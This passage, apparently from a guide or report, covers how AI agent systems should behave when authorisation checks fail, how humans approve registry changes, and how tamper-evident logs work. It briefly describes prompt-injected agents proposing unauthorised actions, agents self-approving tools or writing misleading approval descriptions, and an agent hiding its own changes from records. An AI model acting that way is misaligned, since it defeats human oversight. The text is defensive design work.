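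In a recall notice covering 950 vehicles, Cruise told the US road-safety regulator that its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so it carried out its usual response of moving the car out of traffic. That would be sensible after many minor collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another crash. In this case it injured someone who was already hurt. Cruise changed the software to keep the car stationary in such cases.

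The two cases are reasons not to make either "stop" or "finish" the universal safe response. Waymo's cars needed to clear the junction, and Cruise's car needed to stay where it was. The safer response depends on what is happening around the machine, which its sensors may have misread.

The same problem can occur in ordinary software. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 supplier records from an old database to a new one. It copies each record, deletes the original, and switches the payment software to the new database once all the records have been moved. After 6,000 records, the registry becomes unreadable and the enforcement point blocks the agent's next action. The payment software still uses the old database, which now has only 4,000 suppliers. The other 6,000 can't be paid, even though their records are intact in the new database.

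Finishing the job would fix this, but so would restoring the old records. A safer plan would be to copy all 10,000 records, check the copy, switch the payment software to it, and only then delete the originals. If the agent stopped before the switch, the old database would still work.

Some databases can also group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent stops partway through, the database discards the changes. But transactions rarely extend across separate companies, and a database cannot undo an email or a bank transfer that the agent has already sent.

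Before an agent starts a group of steps that belong together, the software should check permission for the whole group and obtain permission for the steps needed to undo the work. If a later check cannot be completed, the agent can return to the last consistent state or finish a short, defined group of steps before stopping. This exception must be narrow, because if it covered the agent's entire goal, the agent could avoid every later check by starting a large job early.

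### Emergency actions that do not need the list

An agent system can refuse ordinary actions and still permit a few that limit harm. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes this for robots controlled by language models. An authorised operator signs a "mission" that names the robot, its permitted actions, objects and locations, and an expiry time. Each proposed action must pass two independent checks, one against the mission and one for physical safety.

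In one example, a hospital robot must take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, it reads a notice that the station has closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The new route is physically safe, but a notice cannot authorise a change of destination. The robot can stop and ask the operator, who can sign a new mission if the notice is genuine. If nobody replies, the medicine will be late, even though the robot was right to refuse the change.

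AuthGuard-R refuses ordinary actions if a signature is invalid, the mission has expired, the robot's information is out of date, or the registry or the checking software returns an error. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest approving a small set of emergency actions in advance:

- stopping movement;
- releasing dangerous force;
- returning to a marked safe position;
- asking a person for help.

A separate policy allows the robot to take these actions only under narrow conditions. The robot must never carry out the language model's unchecked proposal just because the authorisation software has crashed.

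Chepuri and Srivastava tested how well the ordinary checks withstood misleading instructions. In 240 trials with two language models, the models proposed 109 actions outside the signed mission, and AuthGuard-R rejected all of them. It also accepted all seven legitimate actions in a separate set of hand-written tests. These results suggest that AuthGuard-R can refuse unauthorised actions, but the researchers report no tests of the emergency set and have yet to connect the system to a full robot simulator.

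In an earlier run, AuthGuard-R accepted an emergency return to base that it should have refused. The robot was supposed to return only if its battery was low, but that condition was missing from the mission. After the researchers added the condition, AuthGuard-R rejected the same action.

An attacker might also invent an emergency. Chepuri and Srivastava consider false warnings that tell a robot to stop, wait or return to base, and note that repeated warnings could keep it from ever finishing its work. Emergency actions should therefore require confirmation from trusted sensors or an authenticated person. A robot can be allowed to stop without that confirmation where stopping is harmless, because a robot that stops too often is usually less dangerous than one that cannot stop. This exception should not apply on a railway crossing, where stopping too often is the greater danger.

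For the invoice agent, the emergency set might include permission to cancel a payment that has not yet left the bank, pause its own queue, and alert a named person. The company should store these permissions next to the enforcement point so that they still work when the registry is unreachable. Even cancelling a payment can harm a supplier who depends on the money, so the company could limit the agent to cancelling payments it made itself.

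### Allowing reads while refusing writes

A system can often allow reading while refusing changes. If the supplier list is unreadable, the invoice agent can still look up an invoice, answer a question about its due date and prepare a payment for later. This keeps the agent partly useful to staff without sending any money.

Google's June 2025 outage accidentally produced a similar division. According to BTW Media, a technology publication, programs already running on Google Cloud mostly continued to serve their users, but customers had great difficulty inspecting, changing or scaling them. This left customers less able to deal with anything else that went wrong. An agent system's monitoring tools should be among the parts that keep working during an outage.

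Reading data can be harmful. An agent whose permission the company has withdrawn could read salaries or customers' addresses, and if it can send web requests, the request itself could carry that data outside the company. The exception should therefore cover only public or low-risk information, and the software should treat any transfer to an outside service as a write.

### Releasing a list in stages

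Both Google and Cloudflare released new software gradually but sent configuration data around the world almost at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies this as the main feature its two outages shared. Cloudflare had wanted to respond quickly to new attacks, but it concluded that it rarely needed to change its whole network almost instantly.

In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes in stages, checks for problems at each stage, and can restore the earlier version automatically. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

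A company with 2,000 agents could send a new registry to 1% of them first, then to 10%, 50% and all of them, with 15 minutes between stages. If the registry wrongly blocks every agent and the monitoring detects this during the first stage, 20 agents stop instead of 2,000. But the last agents receive the registry 45 minutes after the first. If the registry withdraws an agent that has been paying the wrong suppliers, that agent might continue doing so for another 45 minutes.

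The company could send urgent withdrawals by a faster route and limit how many agents one message can stop, so that a mistake would affect only a few. Larger changes would still go through the stages, and an operator who needed to stop everything would use a separate control.

A staged release exposes wrong refusals better than wrong permissions, because nobody complains about wrong permissions. To catch a list that permits too much, the company can include test requests that the new list should refuse, and halt the release if any succeeds. The tests must use the new rules because a fault may not appear until a rule triggers it. Google's quota check, for example, passed through every region without trouble because no policy had yet made the faulty code run.

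### An override that works during the failure

Sometimes a person needs to act while the normal check is broken. Engineers call this kind of emergency access "break glass" access, after the glass cover on a fire alarm. At Cloudflare, it lets certain staff temporarily get extra permissions for urgent repairs.

During the 2025 outages, Cloudflare's security controls kept some staff from the tools they needed. Some internal systems were also unavailable because they relied on the services that had failed. The login page for Cloudflare's customer control panel used Turnstile, a tool that distinguishes people from bots, and Turnstile was down. Customers who were not already logged in and had no separate credential for automated access could not change their settings when they needed to.

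Cloudflare used to give emergency access to only a handful of people, for a limited number of tools. It has since built backup authorisation routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees took part in a practice exercise on 7 April 2026. The exercise is as important as the routes, because staff who have never used an emergency procedure may not manage it under pressure.

Turning something off can cause an outage if the control has not been tested for that use, as happened at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025. Staff were rolling out protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change. They turned the tool off with a "killswitch", which quickly disables a rule. They followed the written procedure and had used the killswitch many times before, but never on a rule of that type. This triggered a fault that had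 gone unnoticed for years, causing around 25 minutes of errors for sites that together accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

An override in an agent system should let a named person permit a particular action for a short time. An instruction such as "ignore the supplier list until further notice" would leave the check off even after the fault was fixed. The agent must not be able to trigger the override or supply the only evidence of an emergency. Otherwise, a misleading document could persuade the agent to activate the override.

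The override also needs a separate log, because the ordinary one may have failed along with the ordinary check. This log should record who used the override, why, what they permitted and when the permission ended. If it is also unavailable, a second person can write the details down and enter them later. That record would be weaker than an automatic one, but waiting for a log to work again could prevent a repair or delay urgent help.

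### How long can the last verified list be used?

Under Cloudflare's new procedures, its bot-scoring system falls back on the last good file when it cannot read a new one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no old file is available, the system fails open to keep customers' websites running. A payment system can also fall back on an old file, but should fail closed if it has none.

An old list is safe only while the facts behind it stay roughly the same. In July 2025, a device that controlled part of Google's network became disconnected. According to Google's timeline, reproduced by Pingoru, the network failed open as intended, and at 07:39 engineers saw no effect on customers. Eleven minutes later, the network's layout changed. Still failing open, the network sent traffic along poor routes, which caused congestion and lost data.

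For an agent registry, the most dangerous change is usually a withdrawal that the old list does not contain. Let λ be the average number of withdrawals per hour and T the age of the list in hours. The expected number of missed withdrawals is

λT

If a company withdraws two agents a day, λ is 2/24. A six-hour-old list is therefore expected to miss

(2/24) × 6 = 0.5 withdrawals

Half a withdrawal is an average over many such periods. If withdrawals occur independently and at a steady rate, the probability that the list has missed at least one is

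1 − e^(−λT) = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

The total time that withdrawn agents remain active grows with the square of the list's age. If withdrawals occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, a list that is T hours old will miss λT of them on average. Each missed withdrawal has been in force for an average of T/2 hours, so the expected total is λT²/2 agent-hours.

| Age of list | Expected missed withdrawals | Chance of missing at least one | Expected time withdrawn agents stay active |
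|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.08 | 8% | 2.5 minutes |
| 6 hours | 0.5 | 39% | 1.5 hours |
| 12 hours | 1 | 63% | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 2 | 86% | 24 hours |

A company can also choose a time limit based on the risk it will accept. To keep the chance of a missed withdrawal below 5%, it would have to stop using the list after about 37 minutes. That limit may be right for large payments, while six hours may be acceptable for writing internal drafts. The software can apply different limits to different actions, as long as none runs past the list's expiry date.

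The calculation assumes that the failure and the withdrawals are independent. An attacker who expects to lose control of an agent has a reason to block the next list, and the old one would almost certainly not include that agent's withdrawal. Withdrawals may also come in groups, for example when a company discovers that one supplier's software has compromised several agents. A company that suspects an attack should immediately stop using the old list for risky actions.

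Old lists also omit new permissions. An agent approved that morning will have to wait until the new list arrives.

### Matching the response to the action

The table shows how these replies apply to a company's agents when the software cannot complete a check. If the check works and forbids the action, only a person authorised to make exceptions should be able to override it.

| Type of action | Response when the check fails |
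|---|---|
| Read public or low-risk information | Allow it and log the failed check |
| Read confidential information | Use the last verified list for a short time, then refuse |
| Write a draft or make an internal change that is easy to undo | Use the last verified list for several hours, then hold the work |
| Send money, publish, delete permanently or disclose data | Hold the action and alert a person, who may permit that one action through the recorded override |
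| Start another agent, grant a permission or change a safety list | Refuse until the check works again |
| Continue a job made up of linked steps | Undo the work or finish the short group of steps approved at the start, then stop |
| Cancel the agent's own pending payment, pause its queue or call for help | Allow it under the locally stored emergency policy |
| Move a vehicle or robot | Take the pre-approved emergency action that suits the situation, using trusted sensors; if someone may be underneath or trapped, stay still and call for help |
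| Repair the list or the checking service | Give a named person temporary emergency access and record it separately |

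## How is a human-approved change to a set of agents made and recorded?

A lasting change to the agents a company runs needs a slower procedure than an emergency override, which permits one action for a short time. Every later check relies on the agent registry, so once someone has added a harmful agent to it, the decision point will treat that agent as legitimate.

A change is anything that alters what the company's agents, taken together, can do or are permitted to do. This includes adding, removing or pausing an agent, or giving one a new permission. Copying an agent counts even though the copy has the same permissions, because two invoice agents that may each spend £20,000 a day could lose the company twice as much as one.

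A change is easiest to miss when an agent keeps its name but gets a new model, new instructions or new tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that a company approved to read a calendar and that later gains access to email or payments. The agent can then do far more, even though nobody has deployed new code. The paper recommends approving an agent again, or reviewing its permissions, when it gains a tool, a tool's format changes or it starts delegating to other agents. Software can replace an expiring password automatically and log the change, because a new password doesn't affect what the agent is allowed to do.

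### The same name, a different agent

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns that an agent may keep its credentials and carry on working after someone swaps its model. A registry entry containing only a name and a list of permissions would not show the swap, so the entry should also include a hash of the agent's configuration.

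*Anumati* (2026), a design for recording which policies an agent has accepted, computes such a hash from the model's identifier, the list of tools, the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and settings that affect how the model responds. The software writes these in a fixed order so that the same configuration always produces the same hash. If the hash changes, the earlier consent no longer suffices. *Recursive Governance* (2026) applies a similar check to the system prompt alone. Each time the agent runs, software compares the hash of the prompt in use with the registered hash. If they differ, it raises an alert and suspends the agent until someone reviews the change.

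A hash detects changes only in what it covers. A provider may update a model that the company rents without changing the model's name, so the entry should specify a fixed version where the provider offers one. The hash should also cover the agent's tool descriptions, because whoever runs a tool can rewrite them. An agent's memory changes every day, so the hash can cover which memory store the agent uses but not its contents. For agents that need more assurance, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a signed list with hashes of the code and model, and a check at run time that the loaded software matches the list.

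*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) gives each agent a permanent name and each revision its own hash, so the agent's history stays in one place while each approval applies to a single revision. The hash changes whether someone corrects a comma or adds a payment tool, so approvers also need to see what changed. *Agyn* (2026), a platform for running agents, stores each agent's full definition as code, so staff can review, compare and reverse changes as they do with other software. Updated definitions take effect on Agyn without a restart, so changes must be approved before anyone applies them.

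### From version 41 to version 42

Suppose version 41 of a company's registry lists 12 active agents. One of them, invoice-reader, copies figures from invoices into a spreadsheet. The accounts manager wants to replace it with invoice-matcher, which compares each invoice with its purchase order. The heads of finance, security and operations can approve changes, and any addition needs approval from two of them.

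At 10:00 the accounts manager submits a complete draft of version 42, a reason for the change, and the hash of version 41, on which the draft is based. An agent could have prepared the draft, since a draft has no effect until people approve it.

Software that no agent controls then compares the two versions field by field and shows the approvers every difference.

| | Version 41 | Proposed version 42 |
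|---|---|---|
| invoice-reader | Active, may read invoices | Retired, no permissions |
| invoice-matcher | Not listed | Active, may read invoices and purchase orders, may not start other agents, configuration hash 9c4e… |
| The other 11 agents | Active | No change |
| Total active | 12 | 12 |

Both versions have the same number of agents, so a summary that gave only that number would not show the change. The old agent's entry stays in the registry. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that withdrawing an agent does not delete its history.

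The proposal names each agent it affects, because an instruction such as "retire every idle agent" might cover three agents when the approvers read it and five when the software carries it out. The workshop paper *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this kind of mismatch "stale consent". It proposes starting with a trial run of the risky action, so that people can approve the effect instead of the instruction.

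The head of security signs at 10:20 and the head of finance at 11:05. Each signature covers the hash of version 41 and the full contents of version 42, so both approvers must have signed the same draft, and any later edit invalidates both signatures. Programs can check these signatures when they load the registry.

Before publishing version 42, the software checks that version 41 is still current. Suppose the head of operations had urgently removed a compromised agent at 10:50, creating a different version 42. The accounts manager's draft would still contain that agent, because it copied the rest of version 41, and publishing it would let the agent run again. The software should reject the draft. The accounts manager can then prepare version 43 from the new version 42 and collect signatures again. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) gives two similar examples of an approval going out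 of date, one where someone replaces the rules and one where the approval covers an earlier version of what finally takes effect.

The check and the publication must be a single operation, or another change could take effect between them. If nothing else has changed, the software publishes version 42 at 11:06 and activates invoice-matcher. The old agent may take longer to stop if it is in the middle of a job.

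### What the record should contain

An auditor needs more than a record of the result to tell whether the right people made the change or what they thought they were approving.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for this change |
|---|---|---|
| Old version and its hash | What was in force before? | 41, 7d1b… |
| New version and its hash | What replaced it? | 42, e05a… |
| Exact difference | Which agents and permissions changed? | One agent added, one retired, with all fields |
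| Proposer and reason | Who asked for the change, and why? | Accounts manager, to match invoices with orders |
| Approval rule | How many people had to agree? | Two of three |
| Decisions, times and signatures | Who agreed or objected, and when? | Security at 10:20, finance at 11:05 |
| Copy of the approval screen | What did each approver see? | The comparison of versions 41 and 42 |
| Result of the version check | Was the draft based on the current registry? | Yes, at 11:06 |
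| Activation | When did the change take effect, and which program applied it? | 11:06, registry publisher |

The company should also record rejected and expired proposals. If two approvers refuse a change on Monday and a third person helps pass it on Friday, an auditor will want to see both attempts.

The Coalition for Secure AI expects companies to be able to tell from their logs which agents were active in any period and what permissions they had. To find the agents active in March, an auditor selects those created before April and not withdrawn before March. The auditor then needs the registry versions in force that month, because an agent's tools may have changed during the month while its name stayed the same.

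An agent should not write this record itself. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) warns that an agent able to switch off an approval step could also omit that change from its own description. The paper recommends recording changes where they take effect and comparing the record with independent observations. In the example, the program that publishes the registry writes the record, and a separate program compares it with what the machines are running. The company must also protect the stored record from alteration.

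### One person to remove, two to add

A wrong removal, like a wrong refusal, is usually easy to reverse, whereas a wrong addition gives an agent authority that it may use at once. Speed also matters more for removals. Suppose each of the three approvers has an independent 50% chance of responding within ten minutes. The chance that at least one responds is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

but the chance that at least two respond is only 50%. If one person can remove an agent and two must add one, a thief with one approver's account can stop agents but not start them.

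The number of approvals should depend on the effect of a change. Removing an account from a denylist gives agents more freedom, so it needs approval from two people even though it is a removal. Replacing the instructions also needs two approvals, because nobody can reliably predict how new wording will affect a model's behaviour.

| Change | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Pause or retire an agent, or narrow its permissions | One |
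| Add, copy or restart an agent | Two |
| Widen permissions or raise a spending limit | Two |
| Replace the model, instructions or tools | Two |
| Retire an agent that monitors or limits other agents | Two |
| Change the approval rule or the list of approvers | Two, or all three |

Retiring a monitoring agent is an exception because it could leave the others unmonitored. A single approver can also do damage by stopping an agent that customers rely on, so the company should alert the other approvers whenever one person acts alone. In an emergency, pausing an agent is often better than retiring it, because its configuration stays ready for use if the alarm turns out to be false.

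The change from version 41 to version 42 removes one agent and adds another, so it needs two signatures. If invoice-reader were leaking data, the head of security should remove it immediately in a separate change and add the replacement later.

No agent should approve its own change, or one that another agent proposes on its behalf. An agent that needs a payment tool to finish a task has a reason to approve the tool, and one that has gone wrong may approve anything. Under the test in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), an approval protects an action only if someone who takes over the agent cannot produce that approval, and only if it covers exactly the action the software carries out. A "yes" typed into a chat fails the first condition if the agent can also write to that chat.

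Agents also tend to click through consent requests that block their task. *Invisible Consent* tested web-browsing agents that had no instructions about privacy, and they accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they made an explicit choice. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and accepting a cookie is far less serious than accepting a new payment tool. Even so, an agent that works in an approver's browser should not be able to reach the approval page.

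### Agents that start other agents

An agent may start a helper for two minutes to read a document. Two people cannot sign for each helper, so they approve a template in advance. The template sets each helper's configuration, permissions and lifetime, and how many helpers may run at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists the right to create other agents as a field in an agent's registration.

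A limit on each parent is not enough. If every agent may start five others and the chain may go three levels deep, one agent can lead to

5 + 25 + 125 = 155

more. The template therefore needs a limit on the total, say 20. The software that starts helpers has to check the total and reserve a place in one step. Otherwise two agents could both see 19 helpers running and each start another, making 21.

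Permissions need a shared limit too. If 20 helpers may each spend £5,000, they can spend £100,000 between them, so their payments should all count towards the parent's budget. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends narrowing permissions at each step down the delegation chain, setting a maximum depth for the chain, and, when one delegation is withdrawn, cancelling every delegation below it.

These limits do not stop helpers from combining permissions that are harmless on their own. One helper might read customers' addresses and pass them to another that can send email. The template can prevent this by forbidding the combination across the whole group, much as *AgentCap* forbids some combinations within a session.

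When a helper starts, the software checks the helper's configuration hash against the template and records the helper's parent, the template's version and the time the helper must stop. With this record, a reader can trace any helper back to the two people who approved its template.

### What the approver saw and what the software did

Many agents write the descriptions that people read before approving an action. If someone has misled the agent, its description may be wrong, and the approver may agree to a different action from the one the software takes.

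Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, sets four conditions for preventing this:

1. Trusted software produces the description from the real action, without relying on the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go.
3. The agent can neither alter the approval screen nor answer it.
4. The approval applies only to that exact action.

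To meet the fourth condition, Weng's prototype stores a hash of the approved action and refuses any action with a different hash. The prototype also produces its own descriptions. It assumes but does not enforce that every action passes through the checker and that the screen is out of the agent's reach.

The second condition proved hard to meet. Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary programs. It flagged 90.0% of them and let 10.0% through as harmless. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, mostly because the program was not on its list of trusted tools. Adding programs to that list would reduce the unnecessary warnings but let more misuse through, because every misuse command it missed used a trusted program. Weng also admits that an earlier version scored perfectly on the author's own test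 cases while missing common forms of misuse, which is a good reason to distrust such scores. No people took part, so the tests did not show whether approvers would have understood the warnings.

A registry change is easier to display than an arbitrary command because the registry has a fixed set of fields. Software can find every difference between two versions without working out what a command would do. Changes to the instructions are harder to review. Software can highlight a new sentence in a 3,000-word prompt, but the approvers still have to judge how the model will respond to it.

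Payment law already requires a similar link between what a person sees and what happens. Kodathala and colleagues point out that under European rules, the code a customer enters for an online payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, and it stops working if either changes. They looked for the same protection in ten programs for running agents. In four of the eight they could test, the action could be changed after approval. None of the ten produced a record of approval that an outsider could verify.

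They then tested an approval screen that trusted software generates from the real action. When simulated approvers compared this screen with the task, the success rate of misleading descriptions fell from 54% to 3%. Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 98% of attacks with this screen and 30% with the agent's own description. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though the researchers attribute most of these refusals to a flaw in their test material. Asking for approval on a second device added no measurable protection over a trusted screen on the same machine. Again, no people took part, so the figures measure how much information the screen provides, not how well a busy manager would use it.

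Even an accurate description of a change can be too narrow. Suppose one agent may edit supplier records and a proposed new one may pay any listed supplier. Each permission looks reasonable alone, but together the agents could add a supplier and pay it without anyone else being involved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that approval screens restate the person's original request, tie the approval to the exact action, show the action's combined effect with earlier ones, and let the person check each claim. A registry screen could show the combined effect of adding an agent by listing any new combination of permissions it creates.

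Approvals can also outlast the situation they were given in. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) finds that agents' stored approvals keep only some of the details that the user saw, so a later action can match an old approval even though the other details have changed. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend including the timing and preconditions in what the person approves, since "approve deployment" is too vague. For the registry, the preconditions include the hash of version 41, and the company could also make unused signatures expire after a day.

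### When approving becomes a habit

People who see too many approval requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent accept 97% of permission prompts. The blog tianpan.co (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% from the company. A high rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would accept those too.

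Anthropic also ran an experiment that gives better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and they might have taken more care on their own projects than in a test environment. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer.

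That reviewer, an AI model that classifies each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers had approved 800 of those, and they caught only six that the reviewer allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%).

Requiring a second signature does little to make up for inattention. If two approvers each catch 13.6% of dangerous changes, and do so independently, the chance that at least one objects is

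1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%

Requiring two signatures gives good protection against one dishonest approver or one stolen account. It gives much less protection when both approvers are in a hurry. In practice, the second may also sign without reading the proposal, trusting that the first has read it.

People will probably review registry changes more attentively than permission prompts, because the changes are rarer and each one matters more. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of its agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with a whole plan, though they may reject one because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

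Fatigue also leads people to turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

The main remedy is to request approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-step filter that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The filter sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys other methods. Some products request approval only when an agent tries to act outside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can affect. Others group related actions into one request, or let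 the person edit an action before approving it.

An automated reviewer also reduces the number of questions, but it brings back the problems of using a model as judge. In one set of deliberately difficult tests, Anthropic's reviewer still missed 7% of attacks after improvements. The company recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems, and adding an agent that can make payments is one such change.

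Kodathala and colleagues suggest limiting how many requests an agent can make, merging duplicate requests and locking out an agent after repeated refusals. In their simulations, an agent that sent many requests still obtained an improper approval 45% to 60% of the time despite these limits. A company could use Anthropic's method to test its own approvers, by occasionally submitting a plainly unsafe registry change that has no effect if approved and counting how many people refuse it.

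### Who may change existing registries?

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent an identity in the same system that companies use for staff accounts. The people responsible for an agent have one of two main roles. Owners manage its settings and credentials, while sponsors are accountable for its purpose and for deciding how long to keep it. According to Microsoft, both can disable or delete an agent. Owners can also re-enable or restore one, but sponsors cannot. Removing an agent is therefore easier than bringing it back because either role can do it, but bringing it back doesn't require more people to agree.

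An owner can be a program instead of a person, which allows automated management. A company that wants people to make every change has to check that none of its agents can act as an owner. Owners are optional. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* explains that only an administrator or an existing owner can change the owners.

Entra creates agents from parent definitions called "blueprints". A blueprint contains credentials, permissions that agents can inherit, owners and sponsors, according to Rencore, a software vendor that documents the data available from Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing a company's agents. One edit to a blueprint can therefore affect every agent created from it, so the approval screen should show how many agents the edit could affect.

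According to Microsoft, Entra logs changes to blueprints as application events and changes to agents as "service principal" events, the category for accounts that software uses. An auditor who wants an agent's full history has to check both types of event.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a public registry of agents, modelled on the system for registering website names. Companies called registrars would verify agents and submit their entries to an operator that keeps the main database. The proposal is an individual's draft hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is not an agreed standard and is due to expire on 24 November 2026.

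| | Entra Agent ID | Drake's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds or edits an entry | Owners and administrators | Registrars, with the agent's own signature for a new device or a move to another registrar |
| Who can withdraw an agent | Owners and sponsors | The agent's operator or registrar, though its identity stays on record permanently |
| Must a person be responsible? | Microsoft says each agent should have an accountable party, but owners are optional | No, a human operator is optional |
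| What is kept | Audit logs of changes, under application and service principal events | Enrolment date, devices and their status, links to any successor, daily copies of the database |

Drake's design lets an agent approve some changes to its own entry. This is reasonable for proving that an agent is the same one as before, because the signature shows that whoever requests a new device controls an existing one. Self-approval would be unsafe in a registry that decides what an agent may do. The draft leaves that decision to other systems, and its standard fields do not include the agent's model, instructions or tools, so an agent could replace all three and keep its identity. A company that adopted the scheme would still need its own registry with approved configuration hashes.

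## How can an auditor tell that the record is complete and unaltered?

An administrator who improperly raises an agent's spending limit can later edit the change log to hide it. An auditor can use cryptography to check whether anyone has altered the entries since the software wrote them. Cryptography cannot reveal events that the software never logged, so the auditor also has to compare the log with records kept elsewhere.

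### Four changes in a hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it. Suppose a company changes its payment agent's daily limit four times. A real log would use a hash function such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic can show the principle. Multiply the previous value by 37, add the new limit in thousands of pounds, and keep the last three digits. If the chain starts from an agreed value of 111 and the first limit is £5,000, the first value is

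37 × 111 + 5 = 4,112 → 112

The second change raised the limit to £50,000 against company policy, and someone later edits that entry to read £20,000.

| Change | Limit in the log | Original value | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5,000 | 112 | 112 |
| 2 | £50,000, edited to £20,000 | 194 | 164 |
| 3 | £8,000 | 186 | 076 |
| 4 | £12,000 | 894 | 824 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 164 for the second entry, but the log still has 194, and the later values no longer match either. Because this example uses simple arithmetic, a forger could hide the change by replacing 194 with 164 and changing the third limit to £118,000, which brings the third value back to 186. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find an entry that restores the original value.

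An auditor can also use the chain to detect whether someone has moved or removed a middle entry. Removing the last entry goes undetected, because the first three entries still form a valid chain.

### Checkpoints that outsiders hold

Anyone who controls the whole log can replace the last three values with 164, 076 and 824, and the chain is consistent again. To make such a change detectable, after the fourth change the company can sign a statement that the log has four entries and ends in 894, and send it to an outside auditor. If someone then rewrites the log, it ends in 824 and contradicts the signed statement. The auditor's copy is essential, because an administrator with the signing key could replace a statement stored beside the log.

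A checkpoint protects only the entries before it. An intruder who takes over the log can rewrite everything since the last checkpoint and add false entries from then on. The company could also give its bank a log that ends in 894 and its insurer one that ends in 824. Each log would pass inspection, and the bank and insurer would discover the deception only if they compared their checkpoints.

Publishing the checkpoints makes that comparison easy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for agents that publishes its checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The paper measures the computing work in 100 test transactions and projects the cost of protecting 100,000 events arriving at one a second.

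| Events per checkpoint | Longest time an entry stays unprotected | Cost on the main Ethereum network | Cost on a cheaper network built on top of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

These prices depend on the fees and exchange rate the researchers assumed. The researchers also accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides already trust one. A blockchain is most useful when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. A company with an outside auditor can instead email the auditor a checkpoint every hour.

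### Finding one entry among a million

An auditor who checks an early entry in a hash chain against a checkpoint also needs every later entry. A Merkle tree, which combines the hashes in pairs, removes this requirement. Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, uses Merkle trees.

For a log of four entries, the software calculates a hash of each entry, giving A, B, C and D. It then hashes A with B to get AB, C with D to get CD, and AB with CD to get the root, which the log's operator signs. To prove that the second entry is in the log, the operator supplies only A and CD. The auditor hashes the entry to get B, hashes A with B to get AB, hashes AB with CD, and compares the result with the signed root.

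Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Since

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

a log of about a million entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Another short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged, with new ones added only at the end. An outsider who kept yesterday's root can therefore detect a rewritten log without downloading it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event with a separate key, so a company can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the contents of the rest. But anyone who obtains the master key for a batch, perhaps through a court order, can read the whole batch. The encrypted contents are stored outside the tree, so if the company loses them, the root proves that a record existed but not what was in it.

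### How well did the methods detect tampering?

Shah and Kathrotia report that the Agent Flight Recorder detected edited, deleted and reordered entries, as well as conflicting histories. In the original study, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a log of 10,000 artificial events and tried each kind of tampering at ten positions, including the last two. They repeated the tests as they added each layer of protection.

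| Tampering (ten attempts each) | Caught with no hashes | Caught with a hash chain | Caught with chain and Merkle trees | Caught with public checkpoints as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete an entry | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swap entries | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Show a conflicting history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle trees caught those changes because the software had saved the entry's hash when it closed the batch. Neither method raised false alarms.

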